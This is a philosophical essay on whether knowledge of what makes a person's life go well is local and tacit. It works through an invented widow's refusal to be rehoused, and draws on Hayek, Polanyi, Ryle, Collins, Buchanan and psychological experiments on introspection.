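# Whether knowledge of what makes a person's life go well is local and tacit

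## What it would mean to know what is good for a person

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Doctors, social workers, ministries and relatives all act on beliefs about other people's well-being. A long-standing objection to much of what they do is that people know things about their own good that nobody at a distance could collect. Defenders of this objection often start from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only in pieces held by many people. *Why Libertarians Should Reject State Paternalism* extends the point to a single life, arguing that a central official who tried to plan it would fail, partly because the official could not know all the relevant details of the person's plans and pursuits. The knowledge in question is supposed to be both local and tacit. Local knowledge belongs to one person, situation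 or community and does not follow from general rules. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot.

In an invented case, a widow of 81 lives alone on the second floor of a building with bad windows and old heating. The housing office that owns the building offers her a warm, dry ground-floor flat across town at the same rent, and she turns it down. When the housing officer asks why, she says that she is used to where she is, then that she is too old for all that, and finally that she doesn't know why, but she won't move. The officer, who has seen tenants do well out of such moves, records that she declined and gave no reason.

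Real tenants have been in much the same position. Egan, Lawson and colleagues (2015), in *Neighbourhood demolition, relocation and health*, interviewed members of 23 households from three Glasgow estates that were awaiting demolition, and went back to 12 of them a year later. One tenant, whom they call Barbara, lived alone in a cold, damp flat while under treatment for HIV. She said that "emotionally, I would die inside" if rehousing separated her from a neighbour. Among those who moved, Paul said that his children's asthma and eczema had improved in a dry house that was cheap to heat. Ula, who had been happy on her old estate, moved to a less mixed area, suffered a severe racist assault there and wanted to go back. Carol got her own bedroom but kept sleeping on the sofa. Interviews with so few people cannot show how common these outcomes are, and the tenants may have been wrong about the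 causes. But they give the housing officer a reason to doubt that moving to a better flat always improves a tenant's life.

### Three accounts of a person's good

Whether the widow knows her own good depends on what a person's good is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines it as what is ultimately, or non-instrumentally, good *for* someone. Giving money to charity may be morally good without being good for the giver. Wealth falls outside the definition because it is valuable only as a means to something else (Happier Lives Institute, *The philosophy of wellbeing*, 2025). In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) divided theories of well-being into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his division.

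Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right, the widow is very well placed to know how her life is going today, since she feels the pleasure and pain herself. She can only predict how she would feel next winter in a flat where she has never slept, and she could be wrong.

Desire theorists hold that what is good for people is getting what they want. Chris Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard version, a desire is fulfilled if the wanted thing happens, even if the person doesn't notice. So the widow may know better than anyone what she wants while somebody else knows whether she is getting it. Suppose she wants above all to stay near her neighbour, who has privately decided to leave in the spring. The neighbour then knows something about the widow's good that the widow does not. Some desire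 theorists count only what a person would want if fully informed, and on their view the widow's actual refusal is at best evidence of what is good for her.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people find out what belongs on the list by reflective judgement, and the other two theories rest on nothing firmer. The widow has no special standing to judge whether friendship makes lives better, though she may well have special standing to judge how much friendship there is on her staircase.

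Two cases in Guy Fletcher's *Knowing What's Good for You* show how much judgments about a person's well-being depend on the choice of theory. Delphine believes that she has a loving husband and good friends. They are all undercover police officers monitoring her by mistake, and her husband does not care about her. Hillary, a scientist at a remote station, wants three things: the league title for Leicester City, recognition for her research and readers for her fiction. She has all three but cannot find out, and is miserable. A hedonist will say that Delphine's life is going well so long as she never finds out, and that Hillary's is going badly. A desire theorist will say the reverse, and will add that Delphine's husband is a better judge of how she is doing than she is.

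Samuel Clark's *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* describes a scale of how easily people can know their own well-being. It runs from transparent, like pain, about which the sufferer cannot be mistaken, to opaque, like a spot of paint on the forehead that only other people can see. Clark thinks the transparent extreme is plainly false, and gives the example of a small child who wants to explore the electrical sockets. Eric Wiland, in *Knowing well-being*, defends a thesis close to that extreme, that people are doing well if and only if they know that they are, though he has some doubts about it. The common remark that nobody knows a person's good better than that person therefore depends on a theory of well-being. It is most defensible under hedonism, but even then only about how the person is doing at the present moment.

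### Constituents, causes and the decision itself

Someone who claims to know what is good for the widow might be claiming any of three things.

Knowledge of the constituents of well-being, the things a good life consists in, differs from knowledge of its causes, the things that bring it about. Clark illustrates the difference with the questions of what health is and whether smoking is bad for it. Brown and Potter (2024) describe the same division between academic disciplines, with philosophers asking what well-being is and psychologists asking about its causes, correlates and consequences. *The Elements of Well-Being* gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of merely instrumental goods, and a working boiler is surely another. The housing officer's strength is knowledge of causes. Researchers have poor evidence that redeveloping housing improves health, but Egan and colleagues name better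 heating as an exception. The officer may know more than the widow about what another cold winter is likely to do to her.

*Medicine and Well-Being*, by the philosopher Daniel Groll, considers the parallel case of doctor and patient. Doctors have expertise in the medical means to some parts of a good life, but Groll thinks patients are often far better placed to know which ends matter in their own lives, in part because a doctor may have first seen the chart a few minutes before the appointment. He also thinks a doctor can sometimes know what is good for a patient who disagrees. His example is Mr Johnson, a forty-year-old diabetic with a gangrenous toe that could kill him if it isn't removed. If Mr Johnson refuses amputation, his doctor still knows that he would be better off alive without the toe. Groll says this judgement requires no medical training because it is common knowledge about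 what makes a life go well.

The remaining kind of knowledge is knowing what to do here and now, which a person could lack even if she knew all the relevant constituents and causes. The widow might agree that warmth would add years to her life, and that company matters more to her than years, and still have to judge whether to go to that street this spring, with her hip as it is. According to Groll, the best outcome and the best action can differ because a treatment that would be good for a patient who chose it may do more harm than the illness if a doctor forces it on him.

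Defenders of the objection sometimes fail to separate knowing a person's ends from knowing the means to them. The Mises Institute quotes a version from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who calls it the Epistemic Argument. It holds that people know their tastes and situations better than officials do, so they are best placed to identify both their own ends and the best means to them. The premise gives decent support to the claim about ends but much less to the claim about means, since someone can like their kitchen and know its draughts well without knowing what damp does to the lungs.

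None of this settles who should decide. Clark points out that people have the authority to manage their own pensions even though they know far less about pension funds than a financial adviser does. Groll adds that a competent patient who refuses treatment is making a demand, and that a doctor who treats the refusal as just more evidence about the patient's good has misunderstood it. The widow's "no" can likewise be both a decision that the office ought to respect and evidence of what is good for her, though only its role as evidence bears on what anyone knows.

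### Three senses of "local"

Knowledge of what is good for the widow might be specific to her as a person. Perhaps she cannot bear silence, or she wants to be near the front room because her husband died there. The knowledge might instead be specific to her situation, for example that the handrail is on her good side or that her daughter is about to change jobs. Or it might be specific to a community. People on her street may look in on anyone whose curtains are still shut at ten, and everyone who lives there knows this.

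Older people's accounts of home contain all of these. *Ageing in Urban Neighbourhoods* draws on 294 interviews in nine cities in India, Brazil and the United Kingdom, and distinguishes three ways of being an insider to a place: physical (being able to get around it), social (knowing others there) and autobiographical (sharing in its history). The physical kind depends partly on present circumstances, and a person can lose it after a bad fall. The other two involve other people, so those people must hold some of the knowledge too.

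A housing officer would therefore have to go to different people for different facts. Any neighbour could explain the custom about the curtains. The daughter or the caretaker might know about the handrail and the job, though what they know goes out of date. Only the widow, if anyone, knows what the front room means to her.

General research can supply some of the knowledge that looks local. *Residential Environments for Older Persons*, a review of research from 2005 to 2022, reports that older people tend to grow attached to their homes and respond poorly when others uproot them. In a Japanese study it covers, people who took a large part in planning their move were more satisfied afterwards, and reluctant movers did worse. The evidence on physical harm is mixed. One group of care-home residents relocated after Hurricane Katrina had a higher death rate, but the researchers did not separate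 the effect of the move from that of the new building. Another study found declines in mood, physical functioning and cognition without a significant rise in deaths. An officer could learn all this without meeting any tenants, and it is already a reason to take the widow's reluctance seriously.

### The claim in four parts

The claim that knowledge of a person's good is local and tacit, and so out of officials' reach, contains four separate claims:

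1. The person has the knowledge.
2. The knowledge differs between people or places.
3. The person cannot fully state it.
4. So it cannot reach a planner, meaning anyone who decides for many people from a distance, such as a ministry, an aid agency or an automated system.

The widow's refusal does not establish even the first. Her failure to explain it is consistent with her knowing something she cannot say, but equally consistent with habit, dread of packing up her husband's things, or a false belief that the new flat has no bath.

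Suppose she knows that she would be badly off with nobody nearby to notice if she fell. The same is true of almost anyone who is 81 and lives alone, so the housing office could have written it into its guidance without consulting her.

Suppose instead that her reason is one the other tenants don't share. The woman downstairs has sat with her every afternoon since the funeral, and without that company the tenant could not face the evenings. This knowledge differs from one tenant to the next, but she can state it in a sentence, as Barbara did in Glasgow. If she didn't tell the officer, most likely he asked at a bad moment or she thought it was none of his business.

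Suppose that she really cannot say what it is. The office could still learn from her. It could lend her the new flat for a fortnight in February and see whether she wants to stay, or have an officer spend a few afternoons on her staircase. It could also treat her refusal as information and compare her with earlier tenants who refused, some of whom later moved. None of this requires her to put anything into words, so the step from "cannot be stated" to "cannot reach a planner" needs its own argument. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that the office would learn that she is better off staying but not why, and so would still lack the knowledge behind her choice. It could not work out, for example, that a warm flat two doors down would have suited her perfectly.

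Knowledge can also fail to reach a planner even when none of it is tacit. The widow might explain everything to an officer whose form has room for only one word. A longer form would remove that obstacle.

How much a planner needs to know about people's lives depends on what the planner is deciding. Gil Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, argues that policy-makers deal with populations and rely on statistical measures, so they can ignore disputes about well-being that arise only over single individuals. That seems right for a ministry setting a minimum heating standard, which does not need to know how the widow spends her afternoons. It fits a rehousing programme less well. Egan and colleagues warn that a sound study may find little or no change in an average even when the intervention has pushed people's lives in opposite directions, as it did with Paul's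 family and Ula's.

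## Hayek's dispersed knowledge and whether it covers people's ends

A housing office that works from averages can overlook tenants like Ula. Hayek expected a similar problem, on a much larger scale, if a central authority tried to run an economy from statistics. But he was writing about tin, ships and idle machines, so anyone who applies his argument to what is good for a person has to show that it still holds.

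### The argument of 1945

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, begins with an imaginary planner who has all the relevant information, a given system of preferences, and complete knowledge of the available means. For such a planner, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. Hayek objects that no one is in that position, because the facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. Since everyone plans, he thought the real dispute was over whether one authority should plan the whole economy or many people should each plan their own part. He preferred whichever arrangement would make fuller use of what people know.

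Hayek grants that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, meaning knowledge of general rules. But businesses also depend on particular facts about a time and place. His examples include a shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows of temporary openings, and a trader who profits from local differences in prices. Such facts change constantly, and Hayek thinks economic problems arise only because something has changed. Statistics also omit them, because a statistician has to lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. So a central planner has to leave the decision to the "man on the spot".

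Most of these facts are easy to put into words. The shipper could tell a ministry in one sentence that his ship sails half empty on Tuesday, but by the time the ministry had collected ten thousand such reports, the ship would have left. In *Epistemic problems in Hayek's defence of free markets* (2024), the political theorist Jonathan Benson lists tacitness among the features that Hayek thinks put economic knowledge out of a government's reach. But the 1945 argument does not require the knowledge to be tacit, so long as it is scattered, particular and quick to go out of date.

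The man on the spot still has to fit his decisions to what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thinks prices make this possible. Suppose somebody finds a new use for tin, or a source of tin fails. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer who knows nothing about the cause sees the higher price and uses less tin or switches to a substitute. The extra demand raises the price of the substitute, so its other users economise too, and the same happens with the substitutes for the substitute. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, although perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek stresses that they don't need to know which of the two causes made tin scarcer.

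Nearly everything in the article concerns means, but early on Hayek describes the economic problem as one of using resources well for "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". He gives no argument for the word "only", and his account of prices hardly needs one. If a buyer offers more for tin, the price rises whether or not she is right to want it. But someone who holds that the widow knows what is good for her does need an argument for that claim.

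### The argument from ignorance

Hayek later gave a different argument in the second chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) published a long extract from that chapter as *The Case for Freedom* (1960). He bases the case for freedom on everyone's ignorance, including of their own future wants. If people knew everything they would want, he writes, there would be "little case for liberty". Because usually nobody can tell who knows best, he argues, societies do better to let many people try things, in the hope that someone will come up with "what we shall want when we see it".

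In 1945 Hayek argued that individuals know things the planner does not, but by 1960 he was describing them as ignorant too, even about themselves. He had already said as much in his essay "Individualism: True and False". There, as quoted by the economics website Econlib (2016), he calls the idea that each person knows his own interest best "neither plausible nor necessary" for his conclusions. He needed only the weaker claim that nobody can know who knows best, and that the way to find out is to let everybody try. A follower of Hayek could therefore defend the widow's freedom to refuse the flat while thinking she may well be making a mistake.

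The 1960 chapter extends the argument from means to ends. Hayek writes in the FEE extract that in a free society "men's goals are open". A few people take up a new aim, and in time it may become the aim of most. Nobody knows what another generation will find good or beautiful, or who is right when people disagree about it now. But the benefits he has in mind go largely to other people. He says a freedom that one person in a million uses may be worth more to society than one that everybody uses. This is a reason to let someone try an unusual way of living, but not evidence that it will go well for her.

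Econlib (2017) objects that Hayek overstates the link between freedom and ignorance, since a strong case for freedom would remain even if everyone knew all their future wants. That seems right, because who knows best and who should decide are separate questions.

### Extending the argument to a person's good

Someone who wants to get from Hayek's economics to a conclusion about well-being could argue as follows:

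1. Health, friendship, knowledge and other things are good for people in general, but no general rule settles how much of each is best for one person.
2. The best balance depends on her talents, history and circumstances, some of which keep changing.
3. She knows these particulars and a planner does not.
4. The particulars drop out of any statistics that a planner could collect.
5. So she is better placed than a planner to know what is good for her.

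In a 1991 lecture, the philosopher Douglas Rasmussen applied Hayek's 1945 article directly to living well. He argued that only the individual has the local knowledge to settle the right balance of competing values in his own life. He and Douglas Den Uyl have since developed the theory behind this argument, individualistic perfectionism, which holds that people live well by developing a nature that is partly shared with all humans and partly their own. *The Perfectionist Turn* (Den Uyl and Rasmussen 2014) ties a person's good to the exercise of her nature and not to whatever she happens to want, so the theory is not a desire theory.

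Rasmussen (2024), in *On the Limits of the Limiting Virtues*, lists knowledge, health, friendship, creative achievement, beauty and pleasure among the "generic" goods, and says that they come with no preset weighting. He compares human nature to a piano, whose eighty-eight keys limit what anyone can play but still allow a vast range of excellent music. No single balance of the goods suits everyone, he adds, but there can still be a right balance for a particular person. To find it, she needs the practical wisdom to judge how the goods should balance in her own life, given her situation.

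Shoe sizes differ from person to person, but an assistant with a measuring device can often find a customer's size more reliably than the customer can. Likewise, if the right balance differs from person to person, a planner can't derive it from a general rule, but the person hasn't necessarily found it either. Rasmussen says that people have to become practically wise, and that discovering what suits them takes a lot of effort. His theory gives more support to the claim that the widow has to work out her own good than to the claim that she already knows it.

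He also has another reason for leaving the balance to her, which has little to do with Hayek. He thinks flourishing simply is the exercise of one's own practical wisdom, so an official who imposed exactly the right balance on the widow would fail to make her flourish. This claim is about what well-being consists of, and it would hold even if the official knew every fact about her life.

Economies and lives also differ in how widely the relevant facts are spread. The facts about tin are spread over thousands of people, none of whom could assemble them, but a handful of people hold most of the facts about the widow. An officer could learn a good deal in an afternoon by asking them. The office faces Hayek's problem again when it has ten thousand tenants whose circumstances keep changing, or when the tenant can't answer.

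### Where a life differs from a market

A price reflects what people bid, but you can tell little from a bid about the bidder's reasons. Benson borrows an example from Mark Sagoff, in which someone buys cookies from a girl scout. He may like thin mints, want to support the scouts, want to look generous, know the girl as a neighbour's daughter, or hate to disappoint a child. Several of these may be true at once, and the sale looks the same in every case. Bids also depend on income. If the housing office auctioned the warm flat, a well-paid couple could outbid the widow even if she needed it far more.

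A Hayekian can reply that nobody needs to learn the reasons from the price. Manufacturers save tin without knowing why it is scarce, and the scouts can order more thin mints without knowing why customers bought them, because each customer knows her own reasons and has acted on them. As for income, Benson explains that Hayek judged institutions by whether they improve a randomly chosen person's chances of achieving her ends, not by whether each good goes to whoever would gain most from it. Hayek also expected markets to do more for the poorest than short-term redistribution would. The point about reasons holds wherever people decide for themselves, but it doesn't help an office that has to allocate forty flats at fixed rents, because the officer has to find out the reasons that a price would have let him ignore.

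Much of what matters in a life is never sold, such as a widow's afternoons with the woman downstairs. Economists estimate the value of some unpriced goods from the prices of related ones. They might estimate the value of clean air from how much more people pay for houses where the air is cleaner. But as Benson points out, such a house may also be near a good school or have better transport links, which may explain part of the price difference. A physical description of a good isn't enough to establish its value either, since an owner may treasure one of two identical watches because it is a family heirloom. Economists can ask people what they would pay, but many distrust the answers because respondents don't have to hand over any money.

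But Hayek's point about the man on the spot doesn't depend on prices. The widow can act on what she knows about her staircase whether or not anyone has put a price on it. Hayek also denied that people have a separate set of economic ends. In the FEE extract, he says that people use economic considerations to reconcile their different purposes, and that none of these purposes is itself economic, except for misers and others who make money for its own sake. If the widow heats only one room so that she can afford the train to her daughter's, her wish to visit, which has no price, affects the demand for fuel.

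This reply works for ends that compete for somebody's money, but less well for goods that several people maintain together, such as a street's habit of checking on anyone whose curtains stay shut. Nobody learns from a price that the habit is dying out. Hayekians and their critics have had a similar dispute about the environment. According to Benson, John O'Neill (2012) argued that political institutions can deal with environmental problems better than Hayekians recognise, and that people acting in markets often lack the knowledge to act on environmental values. Mark Pennington and other "free-market environmentalists" replied to critics of markets that governments should only create and enforce property rights in environmental goods, although Pennington has since come to favour a wider mix of institutions. Property rights may well help with a fishery, but it is hard to see how they would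 help the people on that street.

In a market, mistakes cost money, and a shipper who keeps misjudging the demand for cargo space goes out of business. Someone who spends thirty years on an ambition that was never going to suit her has no profit or loss to check, and can't compare her life with the one she would otherwise have had. Even in business, a firm learns from a loss only that customers don't want its product, and the customers learn nothing from it about whether they want the right things.

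Rasmussen sees less of a difference here. He compares the ethical person to an entrepreneur and quotes his earlier work with Den Uyl, in which they wrote that "discovery and disappointment" belong to ethics as much as to business. Hayek likewise wrote that people learn when their expectations are disappointed. That is plausible for choices people make often, since most people will stop booking cruises after three dull ones. It is less plausible for choices they make once, such as leaving a home at 81. Disappointment can also mislead people, because the pursuit of a worthwhile aim may go badly through bad luck.

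In the FEE extract, Hayek also describes a slower test, in which groups with "wrong" beliefs about what is good will decline and the ends of successful groups will tend to spread. But a group could last for centuries on customs that make many of its members miserable, so a custom's survival is weak evidence that it is good for the people who follow it. Hayek himself warned against inferring what our values ought to be from the fact that they evolved.

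### Ends that people form in choosing

The argument so far assumes that the widow has ends for someone to know. James Buchanan, a Nobel-winning economist who greatly admired Hayek, doubted that people always have such ends. In his lecture "Natural and Artifactual Man" he argued that even individuals have no well-defined objectives apart from their choices. Brough and Simmons (2023) explain in *Economics as moral exchange* that Buchanan's natural man reacts to his circumstances in ways an economist can predict, while his artifactual man makes himself into someone by choosing. Buchanan's examples were people who decide to lose weight or stop smoking.

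In passages in Cafe Hayek's *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), a blog post about the lecture, Buchanan also says that someone who spends time and money on learning is becoming a different person, with different preferences. He thought people want liberty to become who they want to become because they don't yet know who that will be.

Some experiments also suggest that people lack fixed preferences. The economist Mario Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, describes two bets, an 8 per cent chance of winning $100 and an 80 per cent chance of winning $10, each worth $8 on average. People put a higher price on the $100 bet but choose the $10 bet when offered both. If they already had a settled ranking, the form of the question should have made no difference. Bets of a few dollars can't show that the widow has no settled wish to stay near her friend, and Rizzo allows that people may have existing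 preferences in familiar choices. He thinks they often lack them when weighing up medical options or writing a living will.

If the widow's preference about the new flat is of this kind, it doesn't exist yet, so neither the office nor the widow can know it in advance. Buchanan's view is therefore as much a problem for the claim that people already know their own good as it is for the planner.

A Hayekian can reasonably answer that an official who chose for the widow would prevent her from ever forming the preference that he lacks. Hayek had already written of things we shall want only when we see them. Rizzo, who is arguing against behavioural economists' use of pre-existing preferences to judge people's choices, draws a more radical conclusion. He says that if people create their preferences as they choose, free choice matters chiefly as an expression of autonomy and not as a way of satisfying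 preferences they already had. This may be a good reason to let the widow decide, but it no longer rests on anything she knows. Her good also doesn't depend entirely on what she comes to prefer. If pain is bad for her, arthritis in a cold flat will be bad for her in that respect whichever flat she chooses.

### The objection from external costs

Benson accepts Hayek's claims about knowledge for the sake of argument and tries to show that they undermine Hayek's defence of free markets. Hayek didn't want to add up people's happiness, because nobody could know enough to do it. He thought he could still recommend lightly regulated markets, since people who trade voluntarily each improve their chances of getting what they want.

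External costs, which fall on people who never agreed to the trade, make this harder. When a factory pollutes a farmer's land, the factory's owner and customers may gain while the farmer loses. To tell whether the market improves people's chances overall, someone has to compare the sizes of the gains and losses. Those sizes depend on the ends and circumstances of everyone involved, which Hayek says no outside observer can know.

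Benson argues that when the market's external costs may be as large as its benefits, Hayek can't say whether the market does people any good. More often the costs are clearly smaller, and Hayek can say that the market is better than no market. But he still can't say whether it would be better with or without a pollution tax, because the tax would also help some people's plans and hinder others'. Benson thinks this problem affects much of a modern economy, since almost every product involves some carbon emissions. The objection counts equally against Hayek's own support for some regulation.

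Defenders of Hayek could reply in several ways. They could say that if nobody can tell whether a tax would help, governments should leave the market alone. Benson answers that, by the same reasoning, a government should keep whatever regulations it already has. They could say that the people affected will bargain their way to a solution, as the economist Ronald Coase showed they could if bargaining were costless, but bargaining among millions of people over carbon emissions is far from costless. Or they could trust markets to solve such problems in future, which Benson regards as speculative and as conceding his point about the present.

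The economist Roy Cordato questions whether an observer can tell that something is a cost. If a man keeps junk cars on his front lawn, his neighbours may hate them, or they may love old cars. Benson agrees about the cars, but he says we don't need detailed information about people's preferences to know that pollution is a cost when it seriously damages their health or property. He also accepts rough comparisons, such as the judgment that climate change has greater potential costs than acid rain. A Hayekian could reply that rough comparisons are often all a government needs. How widely Benson's objection applies depends on how often the options are too close to rank this way.

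Benson argues that Hayek's followers must either insist that knowledge of people's welfare is out of reach and stop claiming that free markets serve it better, or admit that policymakers know something about it and accept more regulation. The second option seems more sensible, and Hayek partly took it when he accepted that prices fail to reflect the harm done by factory smoke and deforestation. But an official can know that smoke is bad for the widow's lungs without knowing whether cleaner air across town would make up for losing her friend's company.

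## Tacit knowledge of one's own good

The officer could ask the widow how much she values her friend's company, but when he asked why she was refusing the flat, she ended by saying that she didn't know. The shipper in Hayek's article, by contrast, could have said that his hold was empty. Anyone who still thinks the widow has a good reason is relying on a different idea, which comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy and corresponded with Hayek.

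### Polanyi on what people cannot tell

Polanyi began his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell", which *Tacit knowledge* (2020) calls his manifesto. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he gives the example of cyclists, who know how to ride but may have no idea how they keep their balance.

Polanyi explains this by the way attention works. Someone who recognises a friend relies on the shape of the eyes and mouth while attending to the face as a whole. Polanyi calls the awareness of the features "subsidiary" and the awareness of the face "focal". He says people can describe what they attend to, but are often unsure or ignorant of what they rely on to do so. Staring at one feature doesn't help, because its meaning lay in what it contributed to the face. *The tacit dimension and behavioural public policy* (Festré and Østbye, 2024) repeats his comparison with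 a stereoscope, which shows each eye a slightly different picture so that the viewer sees one scene in depth. If she takes the pictures out and looks at them with both eyes, the depth vanishes, and she is no closer to knowing how she saw it.

The widow's sense of being at home may work in the same way. It might draw on the sound of the street door and the smell of cooking from downstairs, which she never thinks about. If the officer asks what she likes about the flat, she may mention the view, which hardly matters to her. But Polanyi's examples are skills and perceptions in which people soon discover their mistakes. A cyclist who balances badly falls off, and someone who mistakes a stranger for a friend finds out on greeting him. The widow would not find out so quickly if she were wrong about where she would be better off.

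### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something differs from knowing that something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out two of his arguments. The first is that if people could act intelligently only by first considering some truth, and also had to consider that truth intelligently, they would have to consider another truth before it, and so on without end. The second is that no set of truths would make a stupid player clever as soon as he heard them.

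Critics reply to the first argument that people use facts without considering them. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes without ever thinking that this is how the door opens. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson went further and argued, partly from grammar, that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows, of some place, that she can find one there. Likewise, they said, she knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way.

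An instructor may point to a swimmer and truly tell a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner now knows this fact but still cannot swim, which is a difficulty for Stanley and Williamson's account of know-how. Their defenders answer that a swimmer knows the same fact in a practical way and the beginner does not. Opponents find this answer obscure, and some suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name. *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021) describes the proposal as highly contested.

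Suppose the widow knows how to live well on her staircase: how to pace herself on the stairs, when to knock on her friend's door and how to get through a Sunday. Whichever side of this dispute is right, the housing officer can't collect this knowledge on a form. On Ryle's view, no list of facts would amount to it. On Stanley and Williamson's view, it consists of facts, but she may be able to express them only by showing somebody.

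Knowing how to live a certain life is different from knowing that it is the best one available. A man may be very good at keeping a bad marriage going and have no idea whether he would be happier out of it. That is a question of fact on anyone's account, and he can't answer it just by being good at avoiding quarrels.

Success doesn't prove know-how either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Katherine Hawley's example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. She annoys him every time, yet she doesn't know how to annoy him. Similarly, a woman might feel better every Sunday after church and credit the sermon, when the cause is the two-mile walk. She could then move next door to the church, lose the walk, and not understand why Sundays no longer helped.

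### Why the knowledge stays unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says there is no deep reason why they haven't. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to be told. Collins thinks much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. A good deal of people's knowledge of their own good surely is too. If the widow assumes the officer wants to hear about heating and stairs, it won't occur to her to mention her afternoons with the woman downstairs. He could learn about them by asking how she spent yesterday.

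Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. The person who has it can't describe it, but Collins thinks that science could in principle. The widow may feel on the first landing whether her hip will get her to the second, without being able to say how she tells. A physiotherapist might work it out by watching her climb. The widow can still report her conclusion that she can manage one flight today. An official who needs only that conclusion doesn't need her to explain how she reached it, but he would need the explanation to apply what she knows to a building she has never seen.

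Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. The rules of a language are the standard example. Collins also imagines a martial artist who wins by smashing an opponent's head with a baseball bat. This wouldn't be a right move, because the group sets the standard. Collins thinks nobody can spell out such knowledge, as far as anyone can now foresee. The widow relies on it when she judges how often she can knock on a neighbour's door without becoming a nuisance. Her neighbours know this as well as she does, though on a street with different manners she might get it wrong for months. If Collins is right, the knowledge that nobody could put into words is also the least personal, so it gives little support to the idea that only she can know what is good for her.

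Collins says that personal knowledge is not his subject, so applying his scheme here goes beyond what he claims for it. He adds that his three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. The widow therefore can't tell by introspection whether she could state her reason if someone asked her a better question. Polanyi would have refused to sort tacit knowledge into kinds at all. According to Festré and Østbye, he thought that all knowledge, including scientific knowledge, has a tacit part. If so, the housing officer's expertise is partly tacit too, and tacitness alone can't explain why the widow should know better than he does.

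### A job that feels wrong at once

Many people have known within minutes that a job or a partner was wrong for them. Suppose a nurse visits a clinic that has offered her a job with better pay and a shorter commute. Ten minutes after arriving, she is sure she shouldn't work there, but she can't say why.

She may have seen the receptionist stop talking when the manager came in, which she would soon mention if a friend asked her to describe the visit. Years under a bully may have taught her to tense up at a certain tone of voice, which she couldn't describe but another listener might pick out from a recording. She may have sensed that the staff's teasing was contemptuous, as any experienced nurse would have. Or she may be reacting to the manager's resemblance to her former husband, in which case she has learned nothing about the clinic.

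Even if she has correctly sensed that the manager frightens people, she still has to judge how much she would mind, whether the pay would make up for it and whether the manager will still be there next year before she can conclude that the job is wrong for her. She has recognised thousands of faces and quickly learned of her mistakes, but she has had perhaps four jobs and never found out how the ones she turned down would have gone. The record may be worse with partners. Someone who felt an immediate thrill with three people who later treated her badly has some reason to distrust both the thrill and the boredom she feels with somebody kind.

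First impressions can carry information. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, describes a study in which people watched ten-second clips of 13 college teachers. Their ratings of traits such as enthusiasm and confidence correlated at more than 0.7 with the judgments of students who had spent a semester with the same teachers. Two-second clips worked as well. But the students were judging how effective a teacher was overall, whereas the nurse wants to know whether a clinic suits her. The extract also discusses John Gottman's videos of couples talking, which researchers can apparently use to predict how long a marriage will last by inspecting them carefully. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, who popularised snap judgments in *Blink*, tried to make these predictions and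 did no better than chance.

Written reasons have a different weakness, which is that a decision based on them may leave out what someone has noticed about one particular person, since this is often harder to write down than general considerations. Charles Darwin drew up two columns headed "Marry" and "Not Marry", with companionship in old age on one side and disruption to his work on the other. Both points would have applied to almost any wife, so they were little help in judging whether he would be happy with Emma Wedgwood.

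### Experiments on giving reasons

Several experiments suggest that people who look for reasons can lose track of what they like. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 college students rated five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to the MIT Press Reader, the control group's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.55, and those of the students who gave reasons at only 0.11. In a second study, 243 students chose courses. Students who analysed their reasons, and those who rated every attribute of every course, made choices further from expert opinion, measured by earlier students' evaluations, than the other students did.

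Newell and Shanks are not convinced that thinking about their reasons made the students agree less with the experts. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving their reasons, so they may have had trouble remembering which was which. In an early version of the study, five students gave reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but five people are too few to settle the matter. A more basic problem for anyone interested in well-being is that a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake about her own good.

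The psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues accepted this last point and next measured how happy people were with what they had chosen. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), they showed 43 female students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, mostly of cats with captions. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster to keep, unobserved. In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95 per cent) took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 (64 per cent) who had given reasons.

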